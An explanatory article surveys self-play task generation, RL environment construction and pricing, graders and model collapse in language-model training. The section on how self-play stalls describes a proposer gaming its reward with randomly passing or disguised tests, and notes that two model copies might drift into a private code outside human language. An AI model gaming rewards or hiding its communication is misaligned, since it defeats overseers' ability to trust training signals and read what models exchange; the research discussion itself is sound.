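The proposer's instructions mattered much more than the pass-rate reward. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The best results came from mixing two prompts, one asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code and the other asking it to undo past improvements. Rewarding the proposer for any valid bug worked almost as well as using the pass rate. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the pass rate being a single noisy number that carries little information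 about what makes a bug hard. Training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play did worse than the full loop, so continuing to generate new bugs helped somewhat.

### Calling tools

Many agents work by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a flight search with a destination and a date. In *Tool-R0* (February 2026), Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues trained small models to make such calls using tasks that the models wrote themselves. The model acting as proposer writes a user request, a menu of available tools and the correct call.

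The checker confirms that the proposer's call names a tool on the menu, includes every required argument and uses values that appear in the request, and no tool has to run. The proposer earns the full difficulty reward if the solver's pass rate over eight attempts is between 25% and 75%, and gradually less outside that range. The solver also rates how well the call fits the request. The grader compares the solver's calls with the proposer's, so if the proposer makes a mistake, the solver is graded against it unless a filter catches it. One filter drops tasks on which the solver's answers do not consistently agree with the proposer's.

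In each round, the proposer is trained and then writes 10,000 candidate tasks, 2,000 of which are kept to train the solver. Acikgoz and colleagues report that after three rounds, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters across five benchmarks rose from 24.85% to 47.84%. (The five scores they list average about 47.3%.) The same model trained on existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples averaged between 43.6% and 46.06%.

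Self-play had the best average across the five benchmarks but ranked first on only one, where it scored 83.0% against 72.8% for the best alternative. On each of the other four, at least one of the existing datasets produced a better model. Self-play therefore looks like a good general substitute for these datasets, but a weaker one where suitable examples already exist. The improvement was much smaller, at 4.5 points, for a model with 3 billion parameters.

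Unlike the two previous systems, Tool-R0 uses separate copies of the model to propose and solve tasks. Sharing one set of weights reduced the average score to 30.42%, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to conflict between the rewards for inventing varied tasks and for making precise calls. Training the proposer also mattered more than in the previous systems, and the average with an untrained proposer was 41.65%. Whether a proposer needs its own training seems to depend on the kind of task, so researchers can't yet give a general answer.

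### Longer tasks

In a long task, the proposer may have to explore its environment before it can propose something feasible. For example, it can't sensibly set the task of moving a file before finding out which files exist. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) addressed this by making the proposer carry out each task before setting it.

The proposer explores the environment, states a provisional task and attempts it. It can mark subtasks as complete as it goes, and the program records the state of the environment each time. In a simulated household, for example, the proposer takes a plate from a cabinet, cools it in the fridge and marks this as a subtask, then returns the plate to the cabinet. The final description becomes the task, and the final state becomes the answer. This guarantees that the outcome is reachable, and no person or model has to write a separate test.

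The solver starts from the same initial state but sees only the description. It earns 1 if it reaches the final state. If it fails, it earns the share of subtasks it completed. Long tasks often have very low pass rates, so every attempt in a group may fail, but partial credit can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, music, payments and other uses, about 22% of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without credit for subtasks.

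The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2*s* − 1|, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it is highest when half of them do. The proposer also earns 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. These bonuses could encourage padding, since four subtasks earn 1.2 and the difficulty reward is at most 1. Liu and colleagues checked for this on AppWorld and found that a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task with the subtask rewards than without them.

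They compared the method with two earlier kinds of self-play. In Self-Challenging, a fixed proposer writes both the tasks and the programs that check them. R-Zero trains its proposer but treats the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed. The model had 4 billion parameters in ALFWorld (the simulated household) and ScienceWorld (which simulates simple experiments), and 30 billion in AppWorld.

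| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| RL on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on human-written tasks still beat self-play in all three environments, by 3 to 11 points. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given how much work those tasks take to write. Training on both did best, so self-play can be useful even to a developer who already has human-written tasks. Part of that gain may come from the extra training, because the combined run added 200 steps of self-play before the human-written tasks.

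### What "zero data" leaves out

All four systems do without human-written tasks during self-play, but each depends on things that people made earlier.

| System | Starting model | Environment and checker | Guidance for the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | A Python interpreter | Three kinds of task, an output format and one seed function |
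| Self-play SWE-RL | A coding model with 32 billion parameters, already fine-tuned | Software projects, ready to run, with their tests and history | Detailed prompts on how to create and hide a bug |
| Tool-R0 | Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions | Programs that check the format and consistency of tool calls | A chosen mix of subjects, numbers of tools and numbers of calls, with an output format |
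| Explorer-Zero | Pretrained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters | Three simulated environments with starting states, and rules for comparing states | Tools for marking subtasks, prompts, and bonuses for subtasks and variety |

The pretrained model is the largest of these inputs, and writing tasks in the later stage doesn't change what went into it. The environments differ much more in how hard they are to supply. One Python interpreter can check any number of puzzles. Self-play SWE-RL needs real software, and its checks use test files that must already exist in the original project. The solver therefore still learns from people's judgement of how the program should behave, even though nobody wrote the individual tasks. AppWorld is harder still to supply. Liu and colleagues note that its creators reported five months of human effort to generate its data.

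"Zero data" is therefore accurate only for the tasks and answers at one stage of training. Self-generated tasks still significantly reduce the need for collected data, because a software project that once provided a few recorded bugs can now provide a great many.

### How self-play stalls

Chess players can only win more games by playing better. A proposer, however, can earn the highest possible reward while teaching the solver nothing, as Wei and colleagues show. Suppose the solver's true pass rate on a task is *p*, and it makes *n* attempts. Under the Absolute Zero formula, the proposer's average reward is

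1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where the last term takes account of groups in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this is highest when *p* is about 0.26. With 64 attempts it is highest at about 0.06, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare success. The proposer's best strategy is to hold the pass rate at that value by any means available.

A proposer could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. The solver could never improve on such a task, so the proposer would never have to change it. A checker can reject tests with random results, but a capable proposer could hide the randomness in the program and scramble the code until the solver could not find it. The proposer could also keep making one kind of task harder. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer could add digits whenever the solver improves and never set any other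 kind of task. These are predictions about an extremely capable proposer, and Wei and colleagues point out that it might also need to understand the training set-up to find such strategies.

Milder narrowing does occur in practice, as with the one-line bugs. During Explorer-Zero's training on AppWorld, the proposed tasks developed longer chains of dependent steps, but the share that used more than one app fell from 27% to 18%. The range of functions the proposer used also shrank, and shrank faster without the subtask rewards.

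*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) addresses narrowing by adding a third role, the guide, played by the same model. The guide scores each proposed problem for how natural it is and how closely it relates to target problems the solver can't yet solve. In tests on Lean proofs, the method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the best ordinary RL run would eventually have plateaued. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. This is strong evidence that a plateau can come from the choice of tasks rather than the model's capacity. However, the method needs target problems, and Lean makes both the proposed problems and their solutions unusually easy to check.

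Invalid tasks are a different problem, since the solver may train on tasks that are impossible or have wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring first and took the solver's most common final state as the answer. On ScienceWorld, the resulting agent scored 4.8%, below the untrained model's 7.0%. Making the proposer carry out the task raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. A proposer can also learn to avoid mistakes that a checker catches. The share of Explorer-Zero's proposals that passed its filter rose from about 45% to 80% during training.

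The limits of the proposer's knowledge are harder to overcome. Wei and colleagues imagine a person learning from a Python interpreter alone. The person might master every detail of the language, but would not discover the knowledge contained in real software projects, because it does not follow from Python's rules. A similar limit may have affected Tool-R0. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third, while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had reached the boundary of their knowledge, though limited capacity could produce the same pattern.

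One remedy is occasional help from a stronger model. In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a proposer to predict how often the solver would succeed at each task. When every attempt failed, the program sometimes requested a solution from an outside model, depending on how difficult and unfamiliar the task was. This gave the loop a correct answer to learn from, which ordinary RL would have lacked. The method raised a coding model's mathematics scores by an average of 53.8% relative to its starting scores, with less than 1.2% extra data. That figure includes gains from ordinary self-play, so it does not show how much the outside help contributed. The best model in a field would need such help from people or some other source.

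Another remedy is to base the tasks on material that the model did not write. SPICE, a system from 2025, bases its self-play tasks on a collection of documents. According to Wei and colleagues, it improved general reasoning and did better than self-play without documents. Self-play SWE-RL uses software projects in much the same way. Neither approach is a closed loop, but the raw documents and code they use are far more plentiful than finished tasks.

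Wei and colleagues recommend this kind of grounding and advise against training the proposer so heavily that it stops following its original instructions. They doubt that self-play can improve a model's use of human language unless the training stays grounded in language people use now. Otherwise, two copies of a model could communicate more efficiently in a private code, and nothing in the reward would keep them using human language.

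### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues removed the pretrained model as well in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026). They trained two small networks from random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny language whose instructions change values in memory, repeat steps and output bytes. Every sequence of instructions runs, so even an untrained generator writes working programs. The learner trains to predict each byte of a program's output from the bytes before it, as a language model does with text.

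The generator trains by RL and needs a reward for useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by emitting random bytes. They instead used

*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*), *P*(θ_half − θ_now)⟩|.

∇*L*(*y*) describes how training on the output *y* would change the learner's weights. The second part describes how the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far, with *P* as a scaling factor from the training algorithm. The angle brackets measure how closely the two directions agree. Output that the learner has already mastered would hardly change its weights, and random output would change them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward.

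The learner never trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues tested it on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, all converted to bytes. Its prediction loss fell steadily as they spent more computing power *C*, following

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* *C*^(−α).

A larger α means the loss approaches its floor, *E*, faster as computing power grows. For web text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in earlier work that trained on text directly. For C code, it was 0.116, compared with 0.17.

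Much of this came from the choice of programs. When Cowsik and colleagues drew programs at random from the same language, the loss fell far more slowly. None of 164 million random programs produced the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence, while the trained generator had found programs for both by round 512. The learner also picked up some general skills, such as reversing a string after seeing a few examples.

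These results show that some of what a model learns from natural data is general structure, such as repetition and nesting, which computing power can supply without any data. They do not show that self-play can replace pretraining, because α measures only how fast a model improves, and a model can improve quickly towards a poor final loss. The final loss should be higher for self-play, because a model cannot learn from programs alone which city is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and conclude that a model can learn them only through contact with the world.

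The experiment was also small, using models with fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1/250 the size of the 7-billion-parameter models in Absolute Zero. It was not entirely free of natural data, because Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings partly by measuring the loss on web text and DNA, although they never updated the weights on either. On text and code, training on output from a fixed, hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play.

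A more practical use of self-play may be to prepare a model for ordinary pretraining. A network that started from the self-play weights needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These reductions of 28% and 35% do not account for the computing power used in self-play, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

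## Who builds the environments

A model that writes its own tasks still needs an environment to attempt them in. A Python interpreter is enough for short puzzles, but an agent that will file expense reports or book travel has to practise on realistic software. It can seldom use the real software, because training takes many thousands of attempts and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Developers therefore buy copies of the software, build their own, or have models build them.

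### What an environment contains

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines an environment mainly by five things: its possible states, the actions open to the agent, a transition function, an observation function and a reward. The transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The observation function determines what the agent sees, which is usually only part of the state. On a shopping site, for example, the agent sees a page but not the database behind it.

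A code repository is a fairly simple case. The environment is usually a container, a sealed package that holds the project as it stood just before a programmer fixed a bug, and the grader runs the tests that fail because of that bug. Setting up one of these containers takes relatively little work, so a coding environment often holds just one task, as Barber and Denain note.

Copying a business application takes more work. To replicate a spreadsheet program or the Bloomberg terminal that financial analysts use, programmers have to build the screens, fill a database with plausible data and make each click change the right records. In one task, the agent might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. One replica can support hundreds of such tasks.

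An environment for office work often needs several applications with consistent data. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, gives the example of a boss who asks for help arranging to see someone in Shanghai next week. The agent has to search old messages to find out whom the boss means, check the calendar for clashes and book the trip. If it sends an email, the mailbox has to change. Every record must return to its starting state before the next attempt, and many attempts must run at once without mixing their data. Many sellers still deliver fixed recordings, in which a person has completed the task one way and labelled each step. These are of little use for RL, because an agent that takes a different step may get no realistic response.

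### What developers pay

In Barber and Denain's interviews, which Epoch AI published in early 2026, prices are mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. If a replica supports 200 tasks, its cost adds $100 per task for the website and $1,500 per task for the Slack copy. Sole use of an environment costs four to five times as much as shared use.

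According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas. At $20,000 each, they cost several million dollars in total, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Even that is small beside OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

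Spending more money does not easily produce more good environments. Several interviewees named quality as the main limit on scale. One founder said finding experts was not so hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated and check that they aren't handing the work to a language model. An environment's grader needs many rounds of revision before models stop earning high scores without doing the task. A researcher at one AI company complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", often buggy websites that a model had written with little supervision.

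Software engineers build the environment itself, but Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers designing the tasks in their fields, writing expected solutions and specifying the rewards.

### The case against cheap tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay more per task. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells RL environments for software engineering and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

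Their estimate begins with the length of an attempt. They put a typical attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem at about 20,000 tokens, and attempts at the newest training tasks, in August 2025, at about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They valued a million tokens at $15, the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, on the grounds that the developer could have sold the same computing power at that price. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

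500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

Developers also reuse tasks in later experiments and training runs. Assuming five uses, the total comes to $2,400 of computing for each task.

Erdil and colleagues also argued that data and computing complement each other. A developer who pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 running it has saved little and may have wasted the $2,400. The researchers predicted that AI companies would move away from tasks that programs generate in bulk or low-paid contractors produce, and would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

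The $2,400 is probably too high for many training runs. Erdil and colleagues take the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. The customer price is the right measure only if the developer could have sold all that capacity. Smaller models also cost far less to train. *Own Your Intelligence*, a page from Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, describes training a Nemotron model on 2,500 business tasks in about 11 hours on 128 GPUs. That is about 0.6 GPU-hours per task, or less than $6 at $10 an hour. The model's score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, rose from 34.0% to 57.7%.

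A lower figure does not refute the argument, because computing spent on a broken task is wasted whatever it costs. But the argument supports checking tasks carefully, not necessarily building them by hand. If a model can build a task and a program can confirm that it works, a cheap task can still be good.

### Mining public code

Existing software is the easiest source of cheap environments. Kourabi and Patel describe the automated process behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 projects and kept the accepted ones that described the problem adequately, changed more than one file and added or altered tests. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote an installation recipe listing the Python version, required packages and test command.

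Finally, a program built each container and checked that the programmer's fix made the failing tests pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the pull requests.

A low yield is tolerable when the raw material is almost free. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes a similar process that started from millions of pairs of bug reports and pull requests. A model installed the software and ran the tests, and DeepSeek trained on 24,667 of the resulting tasks. Private code is harder to get. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their repositories.

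Some of these environments are still broken. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reported the results of rechecking several public collections. The company applied the known fix to each task in a fresh container, where the tests should pass, and retried failures to separate unreliable tests from broken ones. For some collections, it also ran the tests without any fix to catch tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

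| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego (real bugs) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The last figure probably overstates the share of faulty tasks, because Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages whose containers were mostly broken. Other faults included tests that needed a network connection and expected outputs that had changed over time. At Mechanize's price of $2,400 per task, a collection with 15% broken tasks could waste an average of $360 per task, enough to pay for a lot of checking.

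These checks cannot detect a test that is too narrow, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message and so rejects a different but correct fix. The original fix always passes because its author wrote the test to match. Human review does not reliably solve this either. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for fairness, but Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using it and that an inspection of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

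### Environments written by models

A bug fix comes with working software and tests, but most other kinds of work do not. For that other work, DeepSeek had a model write the environment, the task and the grader together.

The model starts with a category, such as planning a trip, and a container with a command line and a search tool. It collects data about hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for the agent, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. Next it proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function can use the tools but cannot read the database directly, which ensures that an agent with the same tools could find the answer. If the solution fails the check, the model revises one of the functions. It then makes the task harder and repeats the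 process, adding tools as needed.

One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan; the limit is looser for cheaper hotels. An agent has to search many combinations to find a valid plan, but the grader can check one with only a few comparisons.

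DeepSeek kept a task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, though DeepSeek did not report how many it discarded. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12% at the first attempt, and the best of three models from other companies solved 62%.

DeepSeek also tested whether this practice carried over to other software. It took a version of its model that had not yet had RL and trained it only on the model-written tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whose environments had not appeared in training. RL on search and coding alone did not improve results on these tests. This is good evidence that synthetic environments can teach general skills, and that other environments are still needed even when coding tasks are plentiful.

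However, the same model wrote the task, the solution and the grader, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent. The model could have misunderstood what a traveller wants and repeated the mistake in all three. Requiring one success in 100 attempts removes impossible tasks, but not tasks whose grader accepts a bad plan.

Model-written environments were also a small part of DeepSeek's training material, at about 5% of the agent tasks.

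| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| General tasks, such as trip planning | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

At the prices Barber and Denain heard, buying all 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $171 million. That explains much of automation's appeal, even if the automated tasks are somewhat worse.

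Other developers give the model more real material. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes extracting office workflows from web pages, finding real public files that match them, and having a model write instructions, reference answers and grading criteria around them. Earlier systems relied heavily on files that models invented. *IQuest-Q1* describes using public software interfaces and usage logs with identifying details removed, which show how real tasks are structured and where agents commonly fail. For scientific and industrial work, *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes starting from a set of real-world scenarios, for which an agent retrieves data and files. Its developers applied the process first to semiconductors and then to game development.

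Tasks of this kind can help train very capable agents. The largest model in *QUEST* (2026), which learned to do research from fully synthetic tasks, had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents across eight benchmarks. Its training combined mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL, so the result does not show how much RL contributed.

### Reshaping an existing environment

An environment, whoever built it, becomes less useful as the agent improves. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried altering existing environments to suit a particular agent while keeping the original software and grader.

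They illustrate the method with a task from ALFWorld, the simulated household in which Explorer-Zero also trained. The agent must put a clean mug on a desk. One kind of change, a Stage, alters the starting state by carrying out some actions in advance, such as hiding the mug in a closed drawer. A Contract alters what the agent can do or see, for instance by removing a command that takes it straight to an object. A Chain joins the task to another, such as heating a potato, and the original graders for both tasks must accept the result.

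A language model chooses and writes the Stages and Contracts. It reads a batch of the agent's attempts, diagnoses a weakness, writes a change and has the agent try again. It then accepts, revises or rejects the change based on the new results. In one case, an agent was submitting software fixes without running the tests, so the model wrote a Contract that rejected any submission until the tests had run.

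The method is good at adjusting task difficulty. In a set of 100 household tasks, most of which the agent initially either always or never solved, it raised the share with a success rate between 40% and 60% from 6% to 80%. This could make many more tasks useful for GRPO, which needs both successes and failures on the same task.

The evidence that reshaping environments produces better agents is weaker. In most of the experiments, the agent's weights did not change. Instead, a program extracted written advice from the agent's attempts and supplied it on later tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of household task, the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time with advice from the reshaped environments, compared with 61.4% with advice from the originals. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 52.6% and 49.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

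Huang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL. Reshaping raised its success rate from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar kinds of household task, but lowered it from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar kinds. In a simulated web shop, the rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. These results suggest that reshaping helps RL modestly, but there is no sign so far that the benefit extends to new kinds of task.

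Running the agent uses most of the tokens. On the household tasks, the method used 228 million tokens, of which about 1.5 million went to writing and revising the changes. A competing method that simulated its attempts used 64 million. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, the method used about 137 million tokens, the same as a competing method that also ran its attempts in the real environment.

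The method also needs an environment that a program can reset, which rules out live accounts and most physical robots. It gets more training out of environments people have already built, but it cannot create the initial environment.

### A language model as the environment

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced DreamGym, a system that replaces the environment's software entirely with a language model. The model receives the task, the history of the attempt, the agent's latest action and a few similar steps from earlier attempts. It then reasons about what would happen and writes the next state and the reward. For example, when the agent clicks on a product in a simulated shop, the model writes a short list of what the next page would contain rather than the page's code. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

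Chen and colleagues made this simulator by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded interactions from public benchmarks. Another language model had added an explanation of why each action led to the next state. Like the proposers in self-play, the simulator also writes variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

The table gives success rates for one 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is the simulated shop that Huang and colleagues also used.

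| Training | Steps in the real environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

On the first two benchmarks, training in the simulator worked nearly as well as training in the original environment, and adding a short period of real training afterwards worked better than long real training alone. WebArena is slow and hard to reset, so ordinary RL achieved little there. DreamGym did better with a third to a fifth of the training effort, but its agents still succeeded at only 9% to 15% of WebArena tasks across the models tested. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30%, which is relative to other methods.

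The zero in the table refers only to the agent's own practice. The simulator had learned from thousands of recorded steps in the real environments, though 10,000 were enough for an agent trained in it to exceed 50% on WebShop.

Skills learned in one web environment transferred to the other. An agent that practised on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than one fine-tuned on WebArena demonstrations. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to household tasks.

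Chen and colleagues argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied and actions have sensible consequences. That is plausible for online shops and kitchens, which pretraining text describes at length, but much less so for a company's own accounting system, where the simulator would have to guess what each action does. A wrong guess also affects the grade, because the same model decides whether the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but measures of its diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real system remain under-researched.

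### The work that remains

Automation has removed much of the human work of creating software tasks. People no longer have to write a bug report, install the project or write tests for each new task. The original code and tests already specify what the software should do, so developers now spend their effort designing the process and finding which of the resulting tasks are broken.

In other occupations, much less of the specification exists in advance. As Huxiu explains, a message that an email "sent successfully" does not show that it went to the right person with the right attachment. Experts therefore break a good result into separate criteria, and some tasks need 40 or 50, or even more than a hundred. Old company records help make the setting realistic, and sellers look for bankrupt firms whose files they can buy. Those files show what employees did, but seldom why. Some companies have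 begun using models to write the criteria. Kourabi and Patel see considerable promise in this, though people still wrote most criteria at the start of 2026.

Tasks for financial work can require a lot of detail. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, describes a test from Halluminate, a start-up that sells environments for such work. Working professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 tasks, which are modelled on private-equity deals. In one task, the agent must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

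Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the complexity of its environments must double every six to eight months, or grow about three- to fourfold each year, to remain useful for training the best models. Wu has an interest in saying so, but complexity does have to increase, because existing tasks become too easy as a model improves. Automation would have to improve at about the same pace to keep the human work per environment from growing.

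### Supply in late 2026

Public environments are now abundant in a few fields. Prime Intellect's July 2026 release offers about 365,000 tasks in a common format, more than four times as many agent tasks as DeepSeek listed for V3.2. Around 198,000 involve software engineering, 137,600 involve search and 28,600 involve work at a command line. The company assembled the tasks from 23 existing collections and has not finished checking them. The total includes about 28,000 tasks that the company dropped after checking them. None of the three categories covers copies of business applications, which Barber and Denain's interviewees expected to be a major area of growth.

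Developers still buy RL environments privately. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. Scale AI, an older data company, said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. According to Shao, Halluminate's revenue was running at tens of millions of dollars a year by October, and Wu said its customers included four of the five leading American developers of closed models. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, though that figure covers all kinds of training data.

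Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, told Huxiu that only 2% to 5% of the data the leading developers need exists so far. Mercor profits from the shortage, and nobody can measure the total need precisely. According to Huxiu, buyers have also become more selective. They now test whether a purchase improves the model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

Buyers also use automation to expand what they buy. A developer that pays for 100,000 examples may turn them into 300,000 by varying them, and the supplier cannot sell that developer the same material again. A supplier that has covered one branch of law then has to find experts in another.

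## Where the reward comes from

An agent learns nothing from even a perfect copy of a company's software until something scores its attempts. The score also makes a model's own output worth training on. Apart from the environment's responses, an attempt contains only what the model could already produce, so the grader has to supply the new information.

### Checking and producing

Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Integrating a function may take several failed approaches, but a program can test a proposed answer by comparing numbers at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that computer scientists study this difference when they ask whether P equals NP, and that psychologists study it when they compare recall with recognition.

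Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a grader adds by the improvement that comes from filtering. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of a model's answers, and *J*(*f*′) the average after a grader has thrown out the answers it rejects. The generation-verification gap is

gap = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader keeps 27 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 49 points over the model's original 30%. Training on the accepted answers moves the model towards 79%. A grader that accepts half of all answers at random keeps 15 correct ones and 35 wrong ones, which is still 30% correct, so the gap is zero.

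The grader can be the same model with a different prompt. Song and colleagues had base models write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics questions and then judge them. They measured how much accuracy improved when the answers were filtered by those judgments. Small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing with nearly every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. With the better methods, the gain from filtering, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. However, when a model trained repeatedly on answers it had approved, the gain from filtering fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. A fixed grader also added less as the model producing the answers got stronger.

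Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Most of the models gained nothing on information retrieval, probably because recognising a wrong date takes much the same knowledge as giving the right one. *The Future of Facts* also cites work in which models are better at producing outputs than at judging them. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right one rises by no more than a constant factor.

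### Training without a filter

Without a grader, a model that trains on its own output tends to get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

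The main cause is sampling. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a subject, a dataset of 1,000 sentences will leave it out about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. In the simplest mathematical version, the next model then cannot recover the subject. Rare material disappears first, and after enough generations every output is the same. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse.

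The result depends on throwing away real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained successive generations of small models on short stories. Prediction error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data. In their mathematical model, replacement adds the same amount of error each generation, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², and the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65.

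Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed share of real data above zero keeps the error bounded. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Both can be true, because a bounded error can still be large.

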